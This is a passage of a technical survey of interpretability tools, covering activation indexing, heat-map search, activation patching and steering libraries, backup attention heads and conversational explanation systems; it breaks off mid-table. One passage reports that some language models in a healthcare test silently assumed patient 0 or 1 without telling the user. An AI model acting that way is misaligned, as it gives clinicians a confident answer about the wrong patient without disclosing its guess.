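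That is about 80 images a second. At this speed, the pixel-by-pixel Shapley map estimated earlier, which needs ten million evaluations, would take 34 hours. A processor a hundred times faster would still need 20 minutes. Dividing the image into 196 square patches reduces this to about 39,000 evaluations, or eight minutes on the old processor and five seconds on the faster one. These rough figures suggest that i-Algebra can be interactive only with coarse features or a faster approximation.

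Computing saliency maps in advance helps with some operators. A system can store the identity map of every image and compute a join by averaging two stored maps. But projection needs a new calculation for every window the user might draw, and anti-join needs one for every pair of images, or about 50 million calculations for ten thousand images.

Storing activations instead of maps involves a similar trade-off between storage space and computing time. MISTIQUE (2018) was an early attempt to manage it. According to He and colleagues, it saved space by compressing activations and storing them less precisely, and estimated which layers were worth storing and which to recompute on request. DeepBase (2019) looked for units whose activations were statistically related to a user's hypothesis. Neither system reduced the number of activations that a search for particular examples had to compute.

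### DeepEverest: finding inputs that activate chosen units

For any group of units in a layer, DeepEverest can find the inputs that activate the group most strongly or those whose activations in the group are most similar to a given input's. For example, a user might take a misclassified photograph, find the three units it activates most, and look for other photographs that activate them to a similar degree.

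Storing every activation of ResNet50 for 10,000 photographs takes 1.35 TB. Ordinary indexes for similarity search do not help much, because each must be built for a specific group of units, and there are far too many possible groups to index in advance. DeepEverest indexes each unit separately. It sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit and divides them into partitions of equal size. It stores only each input's partition number and the lowest and highest activation in each partition. With 64 partitions, a partition number takes 6 bits, while an activation usually takes 32.

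Suppose a user wants the image with the highest total activation for units A and B. There are six images, *a* to *f*, and the index contains:

| Unit | Top partition | Middle partition | Bottom partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *a*, *b* (7 to 9) | *c*, *d* (3 to 4) | *e*, *f* (0 to 1) |
| B | *b*, *c* (6 to 8) | *a*, *e* (2 to 5) | *d*, *f* (0 to 1) |

DeepEverest first runs the network on the images in the top partitions, *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose their totals are 14, 15 and 10. The other three images are in lower partitions for both units, so they can score at most 7 for A and 6 for B, or 13 in total. That is less than *b*'s total, so the search stops after running the network on half the images. The answer is exact even though the index contains no individual activations. Apart from algorithms that make lucky guesses, He and colleagues prove, no correct algorithm can run the network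 on fewer images than DeepEverest by more than a constant factor.

The tests used ResNet50 on 10,000 photographs and VGG16 on 10,000 small CIFAR10 images, and each query returned the top 20 results. The indexes took up at most about a fifth of the space needed to store all the activations. On ResNet50, finding the inputs with the highest activations was 2.67 to 62.8 times faster than recomputing everything, and similarity searches were 1.35 to 63.5 times faster.

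The gain depends heavily on how many units the user selects. For similarity searches in a late layer of VGG16, with 64 partitions, DeepEverest ran the network on 159 images for one unit, 618 for three units and 2,227 for ten. With more units, the distances between images become more alike, so images are harder to rule out. If DeepEverest builds its indexes as they are needed, the first query on a layer is also no faster than before, because it must run the network on the whole dataset.

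The user gets 20 pictures and has to work out what they have in common. If they all show dogs with floppy ears on grass, the unit might respond to the ears, the grass or something else. Photographs of floppy-eared dogs indoors would help to separate these possibilities, but the user has to find them separately. A strong activation also does not show that the unit affects the network's output, which the user can test only by changing the activation and running the rest of the network.

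### MaskSearch: searching heat maps

The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study had to look at individual explanations to notice that a classifier was relying on the snow behind the wolves. *MASKSEARCH* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) searches for such patterns across a whole dataset. One example is a COVID-19 classifier whose heat maps are brightest on the markers at the edges of chest X-rays instead of on the lungs.

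Its basic operation is CP, for "count pixels". It takes a heat map, a rectangle and a range of values, and counts the pixels in the rectangle whose values are in the range. The following query, adapted from one of theirs, finds the 25 images with the smallest share of bright pixels inside the object:

```
select image_id,
  CP(mask, object, (0.8, 1.0)) / CP(mask, -, (0.8, 1.0)) as r
from MasksDatabaseView
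order by r asc limit 25;
```

The dash stands for the whole image, and `object` is a rectangle around the object, which may come from another model that detects objects. The rectangle and the range can be different in every query, so MaskSearch cannot store all the counts in advance. Instead, it divides each map into a coarse grid and the pixel values into a few ranges. For each grid corner and range, it stores the number of pixels above and to the left of the corner with values in that range or higher. Adding and subtracting the stored numbers at a rectangle's four corners gives the count for any rectangle whose edges lie on grid lines.

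If a rectangle doesn't fit the grid, its number of bright pixels gets an upper and a lower limit. In the paper's example, the map has 6 by 6 pixels, the grid squares are 2 by 2, and the user's rectangle is 3 by 3. The smallest grid rectangle that contains it has 8 bright pixels, so the count is at most 8. The largest one inside it has 2 bright pixels and leaves 5 of the user's 9 pixels uncovered, so the count is at least 2 and the upper limit drops to 2 + 5 = 7.

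MaskSearch uses these limits to filter the maps before it loads any. If the user wants maps with more than 7 bright pixels in the rectangle, it rejects this map without loading it. If the user wants more than 1, it accepts the map, also without loading it. It loads the map and counts the bright pixels only if the threshold is in between, such as 4. The count is 6, so it accepts the map. This filter-then-verify procedure always returns exactly the maps that meet the condition.

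He and colleagues tested MaskSearch on Grad-CAM maps they made from iWildCam wildlife photographs and ImageNet photographs. They compared it with two database systems and a Python program that loaded every map. MaskSearch's indexes were about 5% of the size of the compressed maps.

| | iWildCam | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 22,275 | 1,331,167 |
| Index size | 88 MB | 6.5 GB |
| Maps loaded to find those with over 15,000 bright pixels inside the object | 40 | 3,849 |
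| Typical time per query, other systems | about 2 minutes | over 30 minutes |
| Time per query, MaskSearch | under 5 seconds | under 20 seconds |

MaskSearch's speedups reached two orders of magnitude, but they depend partly on the test machine's slow disk, which could read 125 MiB a second. At that speed, reading one set of uncompressed ImageNet maps (about 267 GB) takes 34 minutes, close to the times measured. A drive forty times faster could read them in under a minute, if the processor kept up. MaskSearch would still read far less data, but fewer users would notice the difference. The measured times also exclude making the maps. Indexing every map at the start took extra time, which MaskSearch made up after about ten queries.

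MaskSearch can also combine several maps of one image. For example, a user can keep only the pixels that are bright in both of two models' maps and count them. This measures the overlap between the maps, whereas i-Algebra's join returns their average. CP can take the combined map as input, although the prototype needs a separate index for it.

In *Demonstration of MASKSEARCH*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added an interface in which users fill in a form or draw a rectangle, and can read and edit the SQL it generates. On the iWildCam images, the system cut typical query times from around 100 seconds to less than one. They suggest finding tampered images by searching for saliency maps with many middling values, because an attack may spread the model's attention over irrelevant areas. They do not report how many attacks this search finds, and it would miss an adversarial input crafted to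 have a normal-looking map.

MaskSearch guarantees the pixel counts, but the user still has to judge what the maps mean. Bright pixels outside the rectangle could indicate a misleading cue, useful context or a badly placed rectangle. A search can show that a suspicious pattern is common, but not that it affects predictions.

### Storing the activations of language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute new activations for each token at every layer. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) gives figures for Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. The main activations at each layer are 2,560 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, they take up 5,120 bytes per layer, or 184 kB per token across all layers, while the token itself takes up about 4 bytes as text.

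*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a database that holds about 26 million activations for each model and layer it covers. It stores each activation with the surrounding text, so a user can look up passages that produced similar activations. For Qwen3-4B, that many activations would take 133 GB for one layer and 4.8 TB for all 36. The database keeps its index on disk and runs on a single machine.

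Its search is approximate, so it may miss some of the closest matches, and it compares whole activations. DeepEverest gives exact answers for any group of units, but its index would save less space here because language model activations usually take 16 bits per number instead of 32. The index's 6-bit partition numbers would still need about 50 GB per layer.

Other projects save space by deciding in advance which data they will need. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) keeps only averages for most of its material, and stores activations for individual prompts for 31 selected programming constructs. These per-prompt activations take up 147 GB, and storing them for every construct would have taken 890 GB. The project's records still total about 2 TB.

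Storage also grows with the number of tokens kept. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares methods for detecting false answers from activations. On a large set of trivia questions, one method needs 106 to 122 GB if it keeps 20 tokens per answer and 532 to 608 GB if it keeps 100. The paper's own method needs about 30 GB, and another stores nothing and recomputes activations as needed.

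An index for a single purpose can be much smaller. *HeadMem* (2026) uses some internal signals of Llama-3.1-8B to find the passages in a long text that are relevant to a later question. Its index takes 448 bytes per token, about 290 times less than the data the model normally keeps in memory while reading. HeadMem is not an interpretability tool, and its index would be little use for finding out what a particular unit responds to. Answering a new kind of question would require running the model on the text again.

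## Composable operations on the internals of language models

To find out whether a network uses the information in its activations, a user has to change the activations while the network runs. Researchers do this in language models with a few operations they can combine.

A language model keeps an activation for each token, and every layer adds to it. Each layer consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which is a block of hidden units. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the activation at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

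### Five operations on one pair of prompts

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and a second prompt that names the Colosseum instead but is otherwise identical. A capable model continues the first with "Paris" and the second with "Rome". The simplest operation records the activations of both runs so that the user can compare them or copy them later.

The logit lens expresses a recorded activation as words by applying the model's output matrix before the last layer. If *h*ₗ is the activation after layer *l* and *W* is the output matrix, the scores are

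*W* · norm(*h*ₗ)

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output. i-Algebra's selection operator trains a new output layer at each depth, whereas the logit lens needs no training. But the model learned its output matrix for the last layer, so readings from early layers may make little sense. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a browser interface for non-experts, show the reading at "Tower" after layer 20. "France" came first and "Paris" third.

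Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation for "Tower" into the Colosseum run, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". From the top word in the lens reading, one would have expected "France", so that word did not show what the later layers would do with the activation.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting a head's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's usual output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) therefore replaces the output with its average over prompts that lack the information being tested. For the landmark prompts, averaging a head's output over many landmarks would remove information about which landmark the prompt names, while keeping the information that it names one.

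Steering adds a direction to an activation. A user could subtract the average activation for landmarks in Rome from the average for landmarks in Paris, then add a multiple of the difference during the Colosseum run. Choosing the multiple can be difficult. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre tried to make Llama 3.1 8B obsessed with the tower and found it harder than expected.

| Operation | Question about the landmark prompts | Type of analysis |
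|---|---|---|
| Record | What does the model compute at "Tower" in layer 20? | drill-down |
| Logit lens | Which words is that activation closest to? | drill-down |
| Patching | Which activations carry the difference between the prompts? | comparative and what-if |
| Ablation | Does the model still answer "Paris" without this head? | what-if |
| Steering | Does adding a "Paris" direction change the answer? | what-if |

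None of these operations changes the model's weights, so their effects end with the run, unlike those of a lasting edit.

### What a patch tests

Patching makes one specified change inside the network and measures its effect, whereas an attribution map estimates contributions by averaging over many artificial inputs or, in some methods, from gradients. Patching therefore gives direct causal evidence, but only for the chosen pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of prompts determines what a patch tests. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates where the model processes the landmark, while swapping "the city of" for "the country of" locates where it selects which fact to recall. The result of i-Algebra's anti-join similarly depends on the second input, which serves as the baseline.

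Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the effect by the difference between two logits, here "Paris" minus "Rome". If this is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and 2 after a patch, the patch has closed 6 of the 8 points between the runs, or 75%. Probabilities are less suitable because the same change in a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that ruined the model's ability to name either city might bring it to 0, which would count as 50%, so it is worth also checking the two logits separately.

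The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether it is sufficient to produce "Paris", while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the model answers "Paris" only when two heads both signal the Eiffel Tower. Copying one head's output into the Colosseum run doesn't change the answer, but replacing either head's output in the Eiffel Tower run loses "Paris". If either signal alone is enough, the results are reversed. A user who patches in only one direction could therefore miss both heads.

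Testing components individually takes at least one run per component, so researchers sometimes approximate the results with attribution patching. This method multiplies the difference between a component's two recorded activations by the slope of the output with respect to that component's activation. It takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the slopes, regardless of the number of components. Like an attribution map, the result is an estimate, and it can be inaccurate where the output curves sharply.

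### Libraries for combining operations

The nnsight library gives combinations of operations a precise meaning by representing an experiment as a graph of calculations joined to the model's own computation graph (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). Getters read values from the model, and setters write values into it. The combined graph must not contain a loop. A user can therefore read layer 10, alter the result and write it into layer 20, but can't read layer 20 and write into layer 10 of the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10. Copying from layer 20 of one run into layer 10 of another is valid because it creates no loop.

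nnsight builds the graph before running it, so it can check in advance that arrays have compatible sizes. It can also send the graph to a shared server that holds a model too large for the user's computer. In one example, the line `mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10` activates three hidden units in Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of "The truth is the". The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

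The pyvene library stores an intervention as a configuration file that other researchers can load and rerun. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, demonstrate a chain of two patches with these prompts:

- "The language of Spain is"
- "The capital of Italy is"
- "The capital of Spain is"

The first patch copies the layer-3 activation for "language" into the Italy run, which should now be about the language of Italy. The second copies the layer-10 activation at "is" from this altered run into the last prompt's run. "Italian" is then among the five highest-scoring continuations. This is a modest result from a single example, but i-Algebra cannot express such a chain. Patching is closed in the sense that a patched run still has activations at every layer, so it can be the source of another patch. The logit lens returns words, so its output cannot be used this way.

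Another experiment tested where Pythia-6.9B represents gender when it completes sentences such as "Sarah walked because" with "she". A linear probe trained on the activations was 100% accurate at almost every layer and position, but swapping the gender information between runs changed the pronoun at far fewer layers and positions. The probe therefore detected gender information in many places where the model did not use it, and i-Algebra's selection maps carry the same risk.

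*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) extends composition to whole methods. It stores inputs, activations, gradients and attribution maps in one format, a collection of named arrays. Each method takes such a collection and returns another, so users can chain methods or swap one for another. Poupart used this to compare several versions of attribution patching with activation patching, and found that only those closely related to the gradient gave similar results.

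A common format makes it easy to pass results from one operator to another, but not every combination is meaningful. For example, a user could store an attribution map under the input's name and feed it back into the model.

### What Murano checks

*MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) runs operations as a list of steps, in the order the user gives. All steps share one container of results. Each step declares which named results it reads and writes, and may declare their types. For example, `LoadPrompts` writes `prompts`, and `LogitLens` reads `prompts` and writes `logit_lens`.

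The steps also use the same addresses for parts of the model. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query of attention head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. The query helps determine which earlier tokens the head attends to. Because the addresses are shared, one step can select the most important heads and pass their addresses to another step that ablates them. Some steps accept only certain addresses, and only path patching, which restricts a patch to chosen routes through the model, accepts queries.

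Murano can check a list of steps without running it, confirming that earlier steps supply every result later ones need and that any declared types match. This check assumes that the container starts empty, so it does not suit work that continues from earlier results. During a run, Murano repeats the check on each step's inputs just before that step, so an error may appear only after hours of computation. Murano warns if two steps would write to the same name, but does not check that a step's output has the declared type.

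These checks cover only names and types, so an experiment can pass them and still not make sense. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so the same position number may refer to different parts of the two landmark prompts. A patch between the prompts can then have valid types but compare unrelated words.

### Murano's reproductions

Makou and colleagues tested Murano on two published studies. In one, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, after "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output and two "negative" heads that work against it.

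Murano replaced each head's output at the last token with its output for a corrupted prompt, and measured the change in a score, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Patching the three name movers lowered this score most, and patching the two negative heads raised it most, matching the original study. Wang and colleagues had also found heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but this finding held only in part. Patching the information these heads send to the name movers lowered the score through two of them, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the normal and corrupted runs, but raised it by 4.9% through the third.

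Makou and colleagues then replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages. The score rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, whereas it should have collapsed if the model needed these heads.

In the other study, Marks and Tegmark found directions in LLaMA-2-13B that distinguish true from false statements. Murano averaged the layer-14 activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and added or removed the resulting direction in layers 8 to 14. The score is the share of the original gap between the model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" probabilities that the intervention covers.

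| | Original | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtracting it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The interventions match closely, but the accuracies of probes trained to recognise true statements differed from the original by up to 10.53 percentage points.

A third example shows how steering can fail. Makou and colleagues picked a feature related to California from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They added the feature's direction to Gemma 2 2B at three strengths. At a strength of 420, two of the four displayed texts contained broken or repeated word fragments. At 2,000, all four collapsed into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

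The main code for testing GPT-2's heads took 17 statements in Murano and 35 in nnsight. Makou and colleagues say that these counts do not measure usability, which they did not test. They did not record how long people took or how many mistakes they made.

### Why removing the name movers changed so little

The patching and ablation results seem to conflict, but the two experiments treated the remaining heads differently. When Murano patched one head, it held all the others at their normal outputs, whereas later heads could respond to the ablation. Wang and colleagues had already found "backup" name movers, which take over when the main ones are missing.

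In a hypothetical model with two heads, head A normally adds 3 to the score and head B adds nothing. If A is missing, B adds 2.1, which compensates for 70% of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that percentage from *The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early study of this compensation.

| Intervention | A adds | B adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| remove B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| remove A, B free to respond | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
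| remove A, B held at its normal output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A seems to reduce performance by 0.9 if B can change in response, and by 3 if B cannot. Removing B alone has no effect, so B looks irrelevant. Whether a component is necessary therefore depends on what else is allowed to change. Murano's patches show that the name movers matter most when everything else stays the same, but they do not show that GPT-2 cannot identify the name without them.

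*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers changed the score by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them along with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. The same backups probably explain Murano's result, though Makou and colleagues report no test that also removed them.

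To find backups, Gong and colleagues compare how much each head matters before and after they remove the main heads. In the example, B's importance rises from 0 to 2.1. They rank heads by this increase and score the ranking by the chance that a real backup ranks above a head that isn't a backup. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The method requires the analyst to already know the main heads.

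Researchers disagree about whether backups "take over". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are counterweights that operate all the time. In the example, B's output could be 2.1 − 0.7·A, which is 0 when A adds 3 and 2.1 when A adds nothing. Halving A's output would help distinguish the two explanations. A counterweight would add 1.05, while a backup that switches on only when A is completely missing would add nothing. Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 directions in later layers of four models followed a straight line of this kind. Their task involved judging facts, so the result may not apply to the name movers.

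*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces some compensation to another source, the rescaling that models apply to their activations, which can amplify what remains after an ablation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and measures the output. A single operation is therefore weak evidence for an explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether patching restores the behaviour, whether ablation destroys it and whether the effects hold on new examples. Libraries such as Murano make it easier to run these tests on the same components.

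### Comparing a model across its training

The operations can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) applies the logit lens to up to 38 checkpoints per model in a web browser. Users can move a slider through training, highlight what has changed since a chosen checkpoint, or view two models side by side.

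For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the Pythia models with 14 and 70 million parameters never rank "Paris" first. The 160-million-parameter model ranks it first at training step 32,000, but by the end of training at step 143,000, "Paris" has fallen to third, with a probability of 0.022. For "The capital of Japan is the city of", the 70-million-parameter model ranks "Tokyo" first at only 10 of its 38 checkpoints, the earliest at step 8,000.

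A lower rank for "Paris" does not prove that the model forgot the fact, although Okada and colleagues describe it as learned and then lost. In the Tokyo example, the probability of "the" rises and falls during training, so part of the competition comes from words that are not rival answers. Comparing the logit of "Paris" with that of "Rome" would separate knowledge of the city from a preference for a common word. Okada and colleagues also warn that readings from middle layers can be unreliable, even though their browser version reproduces the original calculations accurately. Patching between checkpoints could test which layers account for a change, but LensLapse only reads activations.

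### Composing explanations

Murano combines experiments, but even when a series of experiments succeeds, explanations of a model's parts may not add up to an explanation of the whole. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine, to set out formal conditions under which they do.

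They separate a model's diagram, which shows its parts and their connections, from the functions that the parts compute. There are two ways to explain a part: label it in the diagram, or work out its function and describe that. The two must give the same result:

label(part) = description(function of the part)

Mathematicians say that such routes commute. The condition fails if a user labels a head "name mover" but the head does not copy names. It also rules out giving two parts with the same function different explanations just because they are in different places.

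This condition alone permits useless explanations, such as calling every part "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could reconstruct each part's function from its explanation, to within a chosen error. If the reconstructions are exact, connecting them reproduces the whole model. They say approximate reconstructions also recover the overall behaviour, but small errors can grow. For example, an error of 0.1 becomes 1 if a later part multiplies its input by 10.

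The reconstruction also depends on which inputs the user tests. The description "adds nothing" fits head B perfectly on ordinary prompts but is wrong once A is missing. Gauderis and colleagues therefore let users measure the error on runs with interventions as well as on ordinary data.

Among faithful explanations, they prefer the shortest. The length in bits has two components, the cost of writing down the model's parts and connections and the cost of interpreting the parts in human terms. Their example is a small classifier that names an animal and its colour from 64 numbers. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection:

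| Description of the classifier | Parts and connections | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one large part | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| separate animal and colour parts, with a link between them | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| the same parts without the link | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

Removing the link saves one connection and eight weights, or 80 bits. The classifier's answers stay the same only if those weights had no effect. The shortest version also shows that the model judges colour separately from the animal.

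A shorter description of the model improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the difficulty of interpreting it, because description length and difficulty are added together. Gauderis and colleagues can guarantee an improvement if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret. Such a code must already reflect what people find easy, which the theory does not measure, and the bit counts in their example do not use one.

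The paper does not test the framework on a trained language model or with human readers, and it leaves automatic searches for shorter descriptions to future work. The framework's measure of length also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge is a poor model of a person.

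## Asking in ordinary language, and agents that choose the operations

Users of libraries such as Murano still have to choose the operations and write the code. Several systems let people ask questions in ordinary English and use a language model to turn each question into operations. In others, the model chooses which experiments to run. Both kinds of system can answer a different question from the one the user asked, or misdescribe a correct result.

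### A grammar for questions

TalkToModel answers questions about classifiers of tabular data. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, give this example: "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" A language model translates it into a query:

`filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`

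The system runs the query and puts the result into a prewritten template. The template also restates the filter, so the answer names the group it is about. The grammar has operations for five purposes:

| Purpose | Operations |
|---|---|
| Choose or change data | `filter`, `change`, `show`, `statistic`, `count`, `and`, `or` |
| Explain predictions | `explain`, `topk`, `important`, `interaction`, `mistakes`, and `cfe`, which finds changes that would flip a prediction |
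| Measure the model | `predict`, `likelihood`, `incorrect`, `score` |
| Refer back | `prev_filter`, `prev_operation`, `followup` |
| Describe the system | `function`, `data`, `model`, `define` |

If the user then asks "what do you predict for them?", `prev_filter` supplies the people over 35. Unlike i-Algebra, the language can select groups from a dataset and return a model's outputs, but it has no operation for looking at a layer.

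Slack and colleagues also checked the grammar's coverage against 31 questions that other researchers had compiled from interviews with designers of AI products. They judged that the grammar could express 30 of them. The questions came from outside the team, but the team had excluded those about the social setting and judged the coverage itself.

To train the translator, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates with blanks for feature names and values. Filling in the blanks produces 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries for a typical dataset. During translation, the system blocks any word that the grammar does not allow next, so every query runs, though it may not match what the user meant.

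For the test, online workers rephrased 50 questions about each of three datasets. The table shows how often the best translator, a fine-tuned T5 model, produced exactly the intended query.

| Dataset | All questions | Query structure seen in training | New query structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% |
| German credit | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% |

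Exact matching probably counts some harmless differences as errors, and current language models are far stronger than T5. But the last column shows a general risk that the translator may handle only familiar combinations of operations well, even when the grammar allows operations to combine freely.

Even a correct query leaves some choices open. `topk 3` does not name an attribution method, so TalkToModel tries SHAP and four settings of LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the wolf photographs. It adds small random noise to the top-ranked feature, then to the top two, and so on up to half the features. It keeps the method whose rankings produce the largest total change in the prediction:

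Σₖ average | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with noise on the top *k* features) |

In a made-up example, a model has two features and outputs 3*a* + *b*. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 0.04 in average size. A method that ranks *a* first scores 0.12 and one that ranks *b* first scores 0.04, so the system keeps the former. This test rewards sensitivity to small changes, which is only one meaning of importance. In a model built from trees, small changes to a feature may cross no threshold and have no effect, even if a large change to the same feature would reverse the prediction.

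### From tables to text

*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends this design to three text classifiers, including one for hate speech. It adds operations that score words or sentences, generate adversarial inputs, find similar training examples and explain a prediction in prose. When a user asks which words matter most, one small model selects the attribution operation and another extracts its settings, such as the number identifying the text. If several operations seem likely, or a setting is missing, the system asks the user to clarify.

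The translator was exactly right on 79% to 84% of the questions that user-study participants had typed. A correct translation does not guarantee an answer, because the tool that looks for changes that would flip a prediction often failed to find any.

A separate language model writes the prose explanations from the text and the classifier's prediction, without access to the classifier's calculations. It can therefore give a sensible reason for calling a tweet offensive when the classifier relied on something else. Participants still rated these explanations higher on average than any other explanation operation. InterroLang cannot compare two models directly.

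### Function calls with hidden results

Current systems usually replace the special grammar with function calling, in which a general language model receives a list of functions and replies with the calls it wants the software to make. The Explainability Assistant, which Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, tested on a heart disease classifier, offers 20 functions. One example is "What did the model predict for patient 42, and which features contributed most?" The language model returns two calls:

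`predict(patient_id=42)`

`feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`

The language model also writes a sentence about what it is going to do. The system's own server then runs the functions and displays the results in prewritten templates, next to the list of function calls. The language model never receives the results, so it cannot misreport them, and the company that runs it does not receive patient records.

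The drawback is that no call can use the result of an earlier one. When a doctor asks what would happen if the most important feature fell by a tenth, the language model cannot identify that feature. The doctor has to read the first answer and name the feature in a new question.

Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 conversational turns. In 97 of these, the right response was to make no call, for example because the user had not said which patient they meant. In 15 of the 97, the request conflicted with the earlier conversation.

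| Model | Right calls and settings | Rightly made no call | Handled conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 mixture of experts | 89.8% | 91.8% | 13 of 15 |
| Gemma 4 dense | 89.5% | 75.3% | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.9% | 67.0% | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.8% | 71.1% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 69.1% | 6 of 15 |

The two Gemma models have almost the same overall score but make different mistakes. The mixture-of-experts version is more cautious, which helps with unclear requests. The dense version is better at carrying details over from earlier turns, getting 95% of those cases right compared with 71% for the mixture-of-experts version. The difference matters to a doctor because a needless request for clarification is usually less harmful than a confident answer about the wrong patient.

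When the user named no patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it. Several models also treated questions about treatment as requests for data and ran explanation functions that could not answer them. The strongest models of late 2026, none of which were among the six, would probably make fewer of these errors.

### Questions about a language model's internals

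*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses function calling to examine language models. In the demonstration, a user uploads a version of LLaMA 2 and asks to see how it attends across tokens for the word "she". One language model rephrases the question, and a router picks the tool whose description is most similar to the rephrased question. Two of the four tools examine attention and activations, one searches research papers, and one measures bias and toxic language.

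The user supplied no sentence, so the language model generates one: "Maria went to the library because she needed a book." The chosen tool computes the attention maps, and the language model then writes an explanation of them. Prasai and colleagues report no error rates, and say the router needs to be more precise where tools overlap.

Two steps here are riskier than in the Explainability Assistant. The language model chooses the input, so a user may mistake a pattern in one invented sentence for a general property of LLaMA 2. It also writes the final explanation, which could be wrong about the attention map, for example by stating that "she" attends mostly to "Maria" when it does not. Without a patch or an ablation, even an accurate description of the map would not show whether LLaMA 2's output depends on that link.

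### What a visible query lets the user check

These systems can fail at three points, and each failure leaves different evidence. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | Where the user could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | The user asks about people over 35 and the query selects those under 35. | the query, or an answer that restates it |
| Wrong function | The user asks about one patient and gets the most important features for all patients. | the name and settings of the function |
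| Wrong summary | The calculation is right but the text names the wrong feature. | the original output of the function |

A visible query can also show how the system interpreted an ambiguous sentence. "Reduce glucose by ten", for example, could mean ten units or ten per cent. Another person can save the query and run it again, whereas the same English sentence might produce a different query next time.

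Users need to be able to read a query to check it. Most people could spot a mistake in `filter age greater than 35`, but a newcomer wouldn't understand Murano's address for an attention head. A query also doesn't show the software's defaults, such as the attribution method behind `topk 3`.

### Agents that design their own experiments

In the systems above, the user decides what to ask next, whereas an interpretability agent receives a goal and chooses each experiment itself, based on the results so far. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on circuits, which are sets of attention heads and MLPs that together perform a task. The agent was given the components of each circuit and had to work out what each component did.

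The agent had four tools: the logit lens, activation patching, a tool that showed which earlier tokens a head attends to, and a tool that showed how the model splits a prompt into tokens. For each component, the agent began with 20 example prompts and some precomputed results. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and requested experiments to test them, often with prompts it wrote itself. On average, it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

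The circuits came from six published studies:

| Task | Model | Components |
|---|---|---|
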